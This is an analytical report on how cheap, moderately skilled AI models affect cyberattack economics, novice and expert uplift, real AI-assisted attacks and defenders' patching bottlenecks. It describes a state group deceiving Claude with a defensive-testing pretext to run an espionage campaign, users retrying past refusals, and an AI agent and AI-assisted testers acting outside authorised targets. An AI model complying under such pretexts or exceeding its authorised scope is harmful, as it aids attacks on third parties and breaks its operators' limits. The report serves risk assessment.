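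Repetition would help less than these figures suggest, because it adds false alarms as well as real ones. Suppose someone ran a model with these average rates three times on each file and accepted any alarm. If the runs were independent, the chance of catching the flaw would rise from 72% to 98%, but the chance of a false alarm on the repaired file would rise from 6% to 16%. An alarm would multiply the odds that a file has the flaw by only about six. Somebody would have to deal with the extra false alarms across thousands of files.

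There were also flaws that repeated attempts might never have found. AISLE tested the small models on 15 flaws it had previously discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The models reliably detected only a handful, and some flaws went undetected by all of them. Fort expects this method to miss many complex flaws in a program's logic too. The two FreeBSD flaws on which AISLE compared the models in detail make small models look more capable, partly because GPT-5.4-nano had discovered one of them itself, so a small model was already known to be able to find it.

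Fort concludes that enough cheap attempts can make up for less intelligence. AISLE's results support this for finding some flaws, including ones that people had missed for decades, but not for exploitation, which AISLE did not attempt in its search.

Stronger open-weight models can also search for flaws at high volume. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. GLM-5.3 is close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, so this is weak evidence about models far below expert level. We also cannot tell from the total how many attempts failed or how much of the work people did. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it as many times as they can afford, and maintainers have to deal with the resulting reports.

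## How could help below expert level change who attacks, and whom?

Most people who break into computers for a living want money, so the price of an attempt affects how many they make and against whom. Over time, such an attacker has to meet a condition that Cormac Herley sets out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*: the average gain from an attack must be greater than its cost. In symbols:

E[G] > C

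The gain is an average over every attack, including those that fail. The cost covers breaking in, but also finding a victim worth attacking and turning the access into money. It helps to separate these costs:

p × (G − m) > a

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G is what a success brings in, m is the cost of turning that success into spendable money, and a is the cost of making the attempt, whether or not it works.

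Suppose a criminal values an afternoon's work at $200, and an afternoon spent attacking one of the invented dental clinics has a 10% chance of bringing in $1,500 after collection costs. The expected gain is $150, so the attack isn't worth the afternoon. If a model can make the same attempt for $5, the attack is profitable even with a 2% chance of success, because the expected gain is $30.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) makes the same argument but lets the chance of success depend on what both sides spend. Attackers can usually improve their odds by spending more, but the extra cost reduces their gain. If AI increases how much each additional dollar improves those odds, attackers can afford to attack systems that used to cost too much to break into, unless the defenders' spending also buys more protection.

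If each attempt takes less effort, criminals could target victims who were not worth attacking before, newcomers could carry out attacks they previously couldn't, and skilled attackers could get more done in a day. These effects multiply, because more attackers could each make more attempts.

### Victims who were not worth the trouble

Attackers have long had to choose between spending months on a single target, such as a bank, and sending the same attack to millions of people to take a little from a few of them. Nobody had the staff to target millions of people carefully. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who works on victims one at a time has to find people of above-average value to make up for reaching so few. This gives most people some protection, even if they are careless.

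Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models could remove the choice. (Carlini was also the first author of Anthropic's later assessment of Mythos Preview.) They describe the value of an attack as:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Most of an attack's cost comes before the first victim, and it doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to break than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier. If an exploit costs $1,000 and each user is worth a hypothetical 25 cents, the attacker needs 4,000 users to break even. If the cost falls to $100, 400 users are enough. Honest researchers have also tended to ignore little-used software because it earns them little money or recognition, so flaws that are easy to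 find may still be there.

Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high severity. They told the developers, but only one replied and fixed the problem.

The model's work cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the time needed to check its reports. If each of the 54 reports took an hour of a $60-an-hour expert's time, a serious flaw would cost $1,170, which is too much for software with so few users. The model could not check the reports itself because it could not yet build working exploits. The need for human checking also weakens the paper's argument that an attacker can tolerate a model's mistakes because a 10% failure rate reduces profit by only 10%. That is true when failures cost almost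 nothing, but here nearly two-thirds of the reports were wrong, and a person had to find out which.

The other half of the argument concerns what attackers do once they are in. Ordinary ransomware encrypts everyone's files and demands payment for their return, even from people with good backups. A model could instead look for whatever matters most to each victim. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a public collection of half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001:

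- A model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its reports were correct. A standard search tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct.
- The search tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet pieced together one employee's extramarital affair from separate messages. No other model could do this reliably, and processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars.

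In a related test, the researchers translated documents containing passwords into ten languages. The standard tool's count fell from about 330 in English to 21 in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, while the model's varied by no more than 6%. Some people have presumably been safer because criminals' tools could not read their language, and they would lose that protection if criminals used models instead.

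These tests show that a model can sort through a victim's data, but not that victims would pay. People also send fewer passwords by email than they did in 2001. Carlini and colleagues concluded that all their attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now". Both obstacles they met have since shrunk. Prices have fallen, and half of the models in Forescout's 2026 tests could write a working exploit unaided.

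Finding the right victims is expensive too. Herley gives an example in which one potential victim in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed to be profitable. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among the rest, which is very hard. If attempts became 100 times cheaper, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, and a sign five times as common would be enough. Cheaper labour would therefore let attackers rely less on good judgement about whom to attack.

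Models may also make automated attacks more selective. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that automated attacks have existed since the first computer worms but treated nearly all victims alike. A reliable agent could decide case by case whether to continue. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that the consequences will fall on organisations that lag behind in security, many of which have escaped attack only because they were not worth an attacker's time. This forecast is based on economic reasoning, and the feasibility tests are the only experimental support for it cited here.

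### Newcomers

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a software flaw in November 2026 after six hours of work with two free AI models. The flaw was in a website add-on with more than 40,000 active installations. An outside security company confirmed it within 24 hours of receiving the report, and it now has a CVE entry. At the start, Otto didn't understand several of the terms the models used and just followed their directions.

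We can't tell from one success how often other beginners fail, and Otto, as a reporter who covers cybersecurity, knows more about flaws than most people do. An attacker would also have to trick a logged-in administrator to exploit this flaw. Still, Otto got a confirmed result with free tools in less than a working day. Otto infers that thousands of people are discovering they can do the same, and that some of them mean harm.

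Controlled trials give a better idea of the average beginner, and the largest one found surprisingly little. RAND ran it for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone then attempted three attacks from start to finish. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

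On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and the technical group was 1.4 times faster. None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from chance. If each group had about 40 novices, the standard error on the 18 points could be as large as 11 points. The trial rules out a dramatic effect on the harder attacks, but an 18-point effect on the easiest one would matter a great deal if it were real.

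AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack, where those with AI did much better than those without. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as the models teaching novices the basics or giving them the confidence to continue. But the models refused some requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to try at least three more times to get an answer.

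*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller experiment by Che, Poveda and colleagues, did find a measurable effect. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. Those with the code got about 0.9 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). When the researchers analysed the eight tasks separately and combined the results, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Weaker participants gained most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers, though some people who do badly once will do better the next time anyway.

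One reason the novices did not gain more from such knowledgeable models may be how they used them. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,299 messages between an AI assistant and participants in a 24-hour university contest. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, they suggest that the participants limited the results more than the model did. Beginners often gave the model too little information, or repeated the same request in the hope of a better answer. But some people with little or no experience used the assistant to learn what they needed, and solved problems they could not otherwise have attempted.

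Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same 17 challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for about $96 and would have come second among the human teams. It chose its own next steps, so the user of such an agent doesn't need to know what to ask.

RAND saw the same change in April 2026, when it gave the challenges from its trial to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models work as agents. The agents, which ran on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had been given eight hours for the harder ones. The agents' instructions contained no real security knowledge, and the person in charge did little more than deal with frozen programs.

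This result is a better guide than the trial to what a novice can now do, but RAND's own researchers ran the agents. We therefore don't know how many novices would install the program, notice when it was stuck or keep going. The targets were also passive, with nobody watching for an intruder. Even so, the user needed little skill. RAND thinks unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon. They used to depend on attack code that somebody more skilled had written, and an agent can now write it on demand.

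### Skilled attackers

The best evidence on people with experience comes from China. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model, and the other could use no AI. Each had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The researchers also let the AI agent try alone.

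| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average severity score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Best score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the authorised targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On average, those with AI produced 2.7 times as many findings in the same working day. They also found more than twice as many serious flaws, so the extra findings were not all trivial.

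Working alone, the agent produced more findings than the average person with AI, but all of them were in the outer, internet-facing part of the network. People with AI got further in, partly by telling the agent what to try next when it reported an obstacle. As with ARTEMIS on the university network, the model lacked direction more than technical ability.

The best single score came from someone working without AI, and participants without AI found 16 flaws, 11 of them serious, that nobody using it found. AI therefore improved typical results much more than the best ones. Half of the participants without AI made two findings or fewer in eight hours, which suggests that many of them were some way below expert level. So the study is good evidence about ordinary practitioners but weaker evidence about specialists.

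The people with AI produced more, but they also made 505 attempts on systems that were off limits, compared with eight by the others. Four people accounted for most of these attempts. An honest tester's client would object to this, but a criminal has no authorised scope to respect. For an attacker, the main drawback would be a greater risk of being noticed, which the experiment did not measure.

Researchers disagree about whether beginners or experts gain more. The security training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. But *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security) reports that the AI teams' advantage in solve rates was largest among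 lower-ranked teams. It also reports that 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

Both accounts may be accurate, since the answer depends on the measure. Only beginners have room to improve on easy tasks, because experts succeed at them anyway, but beginners may fail at hard tasks even with help. The teams also chose whether to enter with AI, so those that did may have been more serious about the contest. The randomised studies are more reliable on this point and suggest that people at several skill levels gain once the AI works as an agent.

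### Is skill what holds attackers back?

A cheaper break-in doesn't help a criminal who cannot collect the money. Herley argues that collecting it is the hard part of most cybercrime. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen funds and send them on in a form that nobody can recall. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits how much thieves can collect, and stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balances they protect. In the dental example, if collection costs left the criminal with only $200 from each success, an attempt would bring in $4 on average and cost $5.

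How much AI helps thus depends on how much of the total cost is technical work. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking the cost of each stage of an attack, much as economists track prices to measure inflation. If technical work makes up a share s of the cost, and AI makes that work k times cheaper, the total cost falls to this fraction of what it was:

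1 − s + s/k

Making technical work ten times cheaper cuts the total cost of an attack by 81% if that work accounts for 90% of the cost, but by only 27% if it accounts for 30%.

Laundering has become easier since Herley described the problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that Bitcoin changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier. A ransomware victim can pay the attacker directly, with no bank to reverse the transfer. This is a reason to expect technical work to be a larger share of the cost of extortion than of password theft, though laundering still costs something. Attackers also need servers and other infrastructure, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that a model can coach a beginner through setting these up.

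Fear of arrest is harder to dismiss, because each further attempt adds to the risk of getting caught. If, for illustration, each attempt carried a 0.1% chance of exposing the attacker, 3,000 attempts would carry a 95% chance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI will help attackers disguise where an attack came from. That may be true of skilled groups, but beginners seem likely to make mistakes that get them caught. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that one novice used AI agents to breach 14 companies but left serious flaws in the work. Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, reports that a researcher at the security company Proofpoint also sees many mistakes by attackers who rely on AI, and little sign of greater sophistication.

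A moderately skilled model could change attacks even though many of them already need no new flaw and not much skill. A stolen password or an old, unpatched flaw is often enough, and criminals can already buy ready-made ransomware tools. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports research from around the time of the Black Hat security conference that found AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the familiar methods.

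This is a good argument against judging the danger by how many zero-days a model can find, but a poor one against the economic case, which never required new methods. Even easy attacks take somebody's time. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is his dog's name. Finding out the name might open that one account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. The work requires no expertise. People were protected because it was tedious, and a cheap model does tedious work well.

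The profit condition also applies more to professional criminals than to other attackers. Some people attack out of curiosity, anger or political conviction, and beginners may misjudge their chances. A botched extortion attempt can wipe a clinic's records even if the attacker earns nothing and is arrested within a week.

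## What does the record of real attacks show so far?

If cheap AI help makes more attacks worth attempting, the effect should eventually appear in records of real attacks. AI companies and security teams publish accounts of attackers they have caught using AI. Security companies also count the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and a few sources count victims. The published cases are the best evidence of how attackers use AI, but they provide little evidence of how common that use is. The counts can show a trend, but it is usually unclear from them what caused it.

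### Attackers caught using AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, detected in mid-September 2025, by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group tricked Claude into believing it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that human operators divided the attack into separate tasks for Claude's agents. The group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but only some attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage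 Campaign* (2025). Anthropic then banned the accounts.

A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled people already, so it mainly gained labour. The models of the time were also well below expert level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that autumn, had a time horizon of only 16 minutes. Such a model could still do most of the work of an espionage campaign when people split it into pieces and supervised the model.

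Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a second case, in which several well-known criminal groups planned to attack many organisations at once with a zero-day in a popular system administration tool. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI.

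There may have been no victims. Google told the software's makers about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the exploit too. The flaw still matters because it was an error in the program's logic, a type that standard automatic tools are poor at detecting.

In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches for security updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update repairs, then writes and launches an exploit. Data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group, but described the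 attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in their code. The tools were fast but left obvious traces, which is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's lack of progress at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests.

The attackers' skill is hard to judge in this case. Somebody had to build the system, but it came with instructions on where to enter account keys, so its makers may have meant it for people who could not have built it. Google considers it highly likely that attackers will keep using such systems because they are easy to adopt and could operate on a very large scale.

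Google found in May that attackers mostly used AI as ordinary customers do, for research and for fixing problems. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Each request may have required little skill from the model, since the advantage came from making thousands of them.

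Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the stronger Mythos or Fable models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is good evidence that attackers find weaker models useful, but not that they would reject stronger ones, which were harder to get or had stricter safeguards. In another case, attackers used Claude to search 1.8 million Android apps for secrets, such as passwords left in the code (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*).

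Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones. These cases cover the range of what attackers have tried, from a state-sponsored group to the novice who breached 14 companies, but they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen or succeed.

### Twice as many known flaws

The security company VulnCheck counts both newly published vulnerabilities and those that attackers have exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026. Another public count had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

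According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), the incident-response association FIRST raised its forecast of the year's CVEs by 46% at mid-year, to about 66,000. The total passed that full-year figure in September.

VulnCheck says that the exploited share has stayed near 1.4%. A steady share of a doubled total is a doubled number of exploited flaws. At 1.4%, the 48,150 flaws of 2025 would correspond to about 670 exploited ones, and the 100,222 of 2026 to about 1,400. But the share was higher in 2025, when VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026). The actual increase is therefore smaller:

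| | 2025 | 2026, to 13 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities published | 48,150 | 100,222 | +108% |
| Vulnerabilities first listed as exploited | 884 | 1,363 | +54% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 1.8% | 1.4% | |

The 2026 figures cover only ten and a half months. If that pace continued through December, the number of exploited flaws would be about 78% higher than in 2025.

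The 1.4% share includes older flaws that attackers first exploited this year, so it is not the share of each year's new flaws that attackers exploit. In 2025, attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws that CyberScoop reports were published that year, or about 1%. That number will grow, since years can pass before anyone exploits a flaw or notices that somebody has.

Most of the increase came after June. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the previous six months. If VulnCheck kept the same method, it added 868 in the next four and a half months, so the monthly rate rose from about 83 to about 190. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several lists, including VulnCheck's, had only 674 for the first eight months, which would put nearly all of the acceleration after August.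 A jump that sudden could reflect a real wave of attacks, a change in how VulnCheck collects evidence, or both.

### Why the harm need not have doubled

A flaw goes on the list once there is evidence that somebody has exploited it. The total harm also depends on how many victims each flaw leads to and how much each victim loses:

harm = exploited flaws × victims per flaw × loss per victim

If the number of exploited flaws rose by 54% while the average number of victims per flaw fell by 35%, the total number of victims would stay about the same. This could happen if attackers had a fixed amount of time and spread it over more flaws. Criminals also have to turn a break-in into money, and having more flaws to exploit does not help them do that.

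Some exploited flaws may have very few victims. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on a free program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. In November 2026 VulnCheck published many new flaws in the program and set up decoys, which are deliberately vulnerable copies that record any attack. Attacks on the decoys began within 24 hours. More than 1,000 followed over 23 days, but they came from only 12 internet addresses, so there may have been only a few attackers.

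VulnCheck automatically added all eight flaws the attackers used to its list of exploited flaws. None is on the more selective list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The attacks hit decoys and harmed nobody, though the attackers would presumably have tried the same thing on real clinics. VulnCheck's own work in this case increased both the number of published flaws and the number of exploited ones.

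The harm could also have grown faster than the number of exploited flaws. AI agents that make each attack cheaper could let attackers reach more victims with each flaw. The list leaves out break-ins that don't exploit a flaw, such as those using stolen passwords.

There is little sign that the flaws AI finds are unusually dangerous. Garrity collected 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Many of the flaws were also only a few months old, so attackers had had little time to exploit them.

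### How soon attacks begin

Estimates of the time from publication to exploitation differ enormously because each company includes different flaws:

| Measured by | Flaws included | Time until exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | All flaws first listed as exploited in the first half of 2026, whatever their age | Median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Serious flaws, third quarter of 2026 | Average of three days; 71% within a week |
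| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, from late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day; 63% within a week |

The Rapid7 figures come from *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the others come from *What 500,000 servers saw* (Garrity and CrowdSec, 2026). Rapid7's three-day average may be a median, because if 29% of the attacks started more than a week after disclosure, a mean of three days would require nearly all the rest to start within about a day.

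All three companies found that many attacks begin within days, but only VulnCheck compared its figures with an earlier year's. Its evidence on whether attackers have become faster is mixed. The fall from 120 days to 80 suggests that they have, but about 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%.

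The median could have fallen even if nobody worked faster, because attackers had more new flaws to choose from. Organisations published 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, which would make the typical exploited flaw newer.

Individual cases are more convincing. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software in early 2026. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. An honest company ran the agent, but AI contributed to these attacks by finding the flaw, whether or not the attackers used AI themselves.

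Attackers may move fastest when somebody publishes a demonstration exploit. Cornelißen cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that when such code was available, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release. AI is making this code more plentiful but less reliable. According to Otto, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of two security fixes in October 2026, but most did not work and AI had probably written them. VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fakes are now common and that many postings contain no exploit. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

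### Victims and losses

Ransomware groups often publish the names of their victims on "leak sites" to pressure them. Pogorelec reports that Rapid7 counted 1,112 American listings in the third quarter of 2026. One quarter's total does not show a trend. These lists also tend to leave out victims who paid quickly, and the criminals who write them may exaggerate.

In Rapid7's data, incidents with government victims rose from 48 in the second quarter to 55 in the third across the ten countries with the most reports. The American total rose from 16 to 25, while the total for the other nine countries fell from 32 to 30. Changes this small could easily be due to chance, and they do not suggest a surge.

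Financial losses would measure harm better than the number of victims named on a website, but loss data is harder to collect. Many victims prefer not to disclose an attack, and those who do may not know its full cost for a year or more. Insurers learn of losses through claims, but the small organisations that cheap attacks would newly threaten are probably the least likely to have cyber insurance. A rise in their losses could go unnoticed for a long time.

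### Who can tell whether an attacker used AI?

An AI company can see how people use the models it hosts, but it can't see what they do with a competitor's model or with an open-weight model on their own computers. The automated system that Google described in November used both leading models and models the attackers ran themselves, so no single company could have watched the whole operation through its own service.

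Google did not believe that the criminals with the zero-day had used its Gemini model, so it had to infer the use of AI from their code. The code was formatted like a textbook example, with many explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had made up. A more careful criminal would have deleted these signs. Investigators are therefore more likely to identify AI in the work of careless attackers, and the known cases may make AI users look less skilled than they are.

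Victims usually know even less about whether an attacker used AI. A dental clinic that has lost its records may find out which flaw the intruder used, but an exploit works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. The speed of an attack is a clue, but ordinary automated tools are fast too.

Reports of attacks also arrive late. Anthropic took about two months to publish the GTG-1002 case, and its September 2026 report goes back to the previous December. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its counts change as past incidents are discovered and may miss some exploitation altogether. Figures for autumn 2026 will probably rise as investigators find more cases.

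Other changes affect the same numbers. Zero Day Clock points out that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so some of the growth in published flaws comes from more complete record-keeping. For this reason, unlike VulnCheck, it does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organisations may also be watching for attacks. Garrity counts 79 organisations that were the first to report at least one exploited flaw in the first half of 2026. CrowdSec, which VulnCheck added as a source only in 2025, was first for 64 of the 495 flaws. Without CrowdSec, VulnCheck might have learned of some of these later or not at all.

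### Is an effect already visible?

Google's counts are some of the best evidence that exploitation is increasing. Greig reports that Google found 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 it found in all of 2025. VulnCheck's totals are also rising. Google's are much lower, presumably because it includes fewer kinds of incident.

Exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while exploited zero-days rose only from eight to 11 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). If the totals include the zero-days, exploitation of flaws that already had a fix nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month to seven. Models are well suited to exploiting such flaws because a fix reveals where the flaw is. Google's researchers think attackers may be finding it easier to use AI on published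 fixes than to discover new flaws.

Zero-days may be increasing too. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August. But if the monthly average of 11 includes August, the other seven months averaged about nine, barely more than in 2025, and one unusual month is weak evidence of a trend.

Sceptics can point to how rarely investigators mention AI. Pogorelec reports that only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked involved operational use of AI, and that people still chose the targets in the documented cases. Christiaan Beek, Rapid7's head of intelligence, says boards confuse a real explosion in the discovery of flaws with an explosion in exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". Garrity calls the impact so far "real but modest" and thinks people have exaggerated the danger.

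The 8% figure probably underestimates how often attackers use AI, because it includes only cases in which somebody recognised its use. Garrity's judgement is based on data up to June, before most of the increase in VulnCheck's list. Rapid7's judgement covers July to September, so it is harder to dismiss, but the company tracked only 43 newly exploited serious flaws in that time.

As of late 2026, there is fairly strong evidence that attackers are exploiting more flaws than in 2025, and AI is likely part of the reason. There is no comparable evidence that victims are losing more money because of AI.

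If the economic argument is right, attacks on small and neglected software should also increase. Content management systems, which people use to run websites, accounted for a third of the flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026, a larger share than in the past. Many of these flaws were in small WordPress add-ons, and Australia's signals intelligence agency has warned of a large campaign against content management systems. This fits the prediction, but Garrity traces much of the longer-term growth to 2024, when security companies began to issue far more CVE numbers for WordPress add-ons. Attackers may have been exploiting some of these add-ons for years without anyone recording it.

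## Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Software makers and security teams use the same kinds of models as attackers, and those models have made it much easier for them to find flaws. But an affected machine is protected only after somebody has confirmed the flaw, reported it, repaired it, and tested and released the repair, and the machine's owner has installed it. AI has sped up the early steps far more than the late ones.

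An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and one target that has not installed the fix. Defenders may have found the flaw and released a patch months earlier, as with the dental clinic that put off installing its patch.

### Where the defender's work slows down

| Step | What models now do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search whole programs in hours or days | Choose what to search |
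| Confirm | Reproduce crashes and build test exploits | Decide whether a real bug is a security flaw, and how serious it is |
| Report | Write detailed reports | Read them and spot duplicates |
| Repair | Draft patches | Check that a patch removes the cause |
| Test | Run tests and try further attacks | Judge whether the program still does what its users need |
| Release | Little | Set the date, publish a warning, adapt the fix for older versions |
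| Install | Little | Find the affected machines, test the update and apply it |

Defenders have to find, assess and repair flaws, and the slowest of these steps limits how many get fixed. Suppose tools find 200 flaws a month in a project whose volunteers can assess 40 and repair 15. The project will fix 15 a month. If better tools find 400, it will still fix 15, and the backlog will grow faster.

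Anthropic's work on open-source software is the most detailed public example. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to its strongest models. It also searches open-source programs itself and reports flaws to their maintainers, the people who look after the code, often as volunteers. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

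| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than were sent to maintainers after review. Some of these had already been reported, but Anthropic says that many others are waiting because of limited capacity. As early as May, Anthropic described the bottleneck as the human capacity to sort and report flaws and to design and deploy patches.

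The backlog has since moved to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones on 22 May. Between then and November, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100, leaving 4,458 reported flaws unpatched. At that patching rate, clearing them would take nearly four years even if no more arrived. However, many may never need a patch, because the reports that skipped outside review include false ones and some real bugs are too minor to fix.

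Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of individual findings, which lists fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries had the status "fixed". Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, 193 had not yet gone out, and the rest were duplicates or withdrawn.

The dashboard's count of 629 patched flaws is a better measure of how much maintainers have repaired than the ledger's count of 217. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, and the ledger marks only 217 of those as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the lower count to argue that Glasswing has achieved little, and points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months. Over roughly the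 same period, the dashboard's count rose by about 200, from the 421 given in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are therefore evidence of poor sorting, although VulnCheck treats them as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. Some of the 419 withdrawn findings fit VulnCheck's explanation better, since that label includes flaws that were already known.

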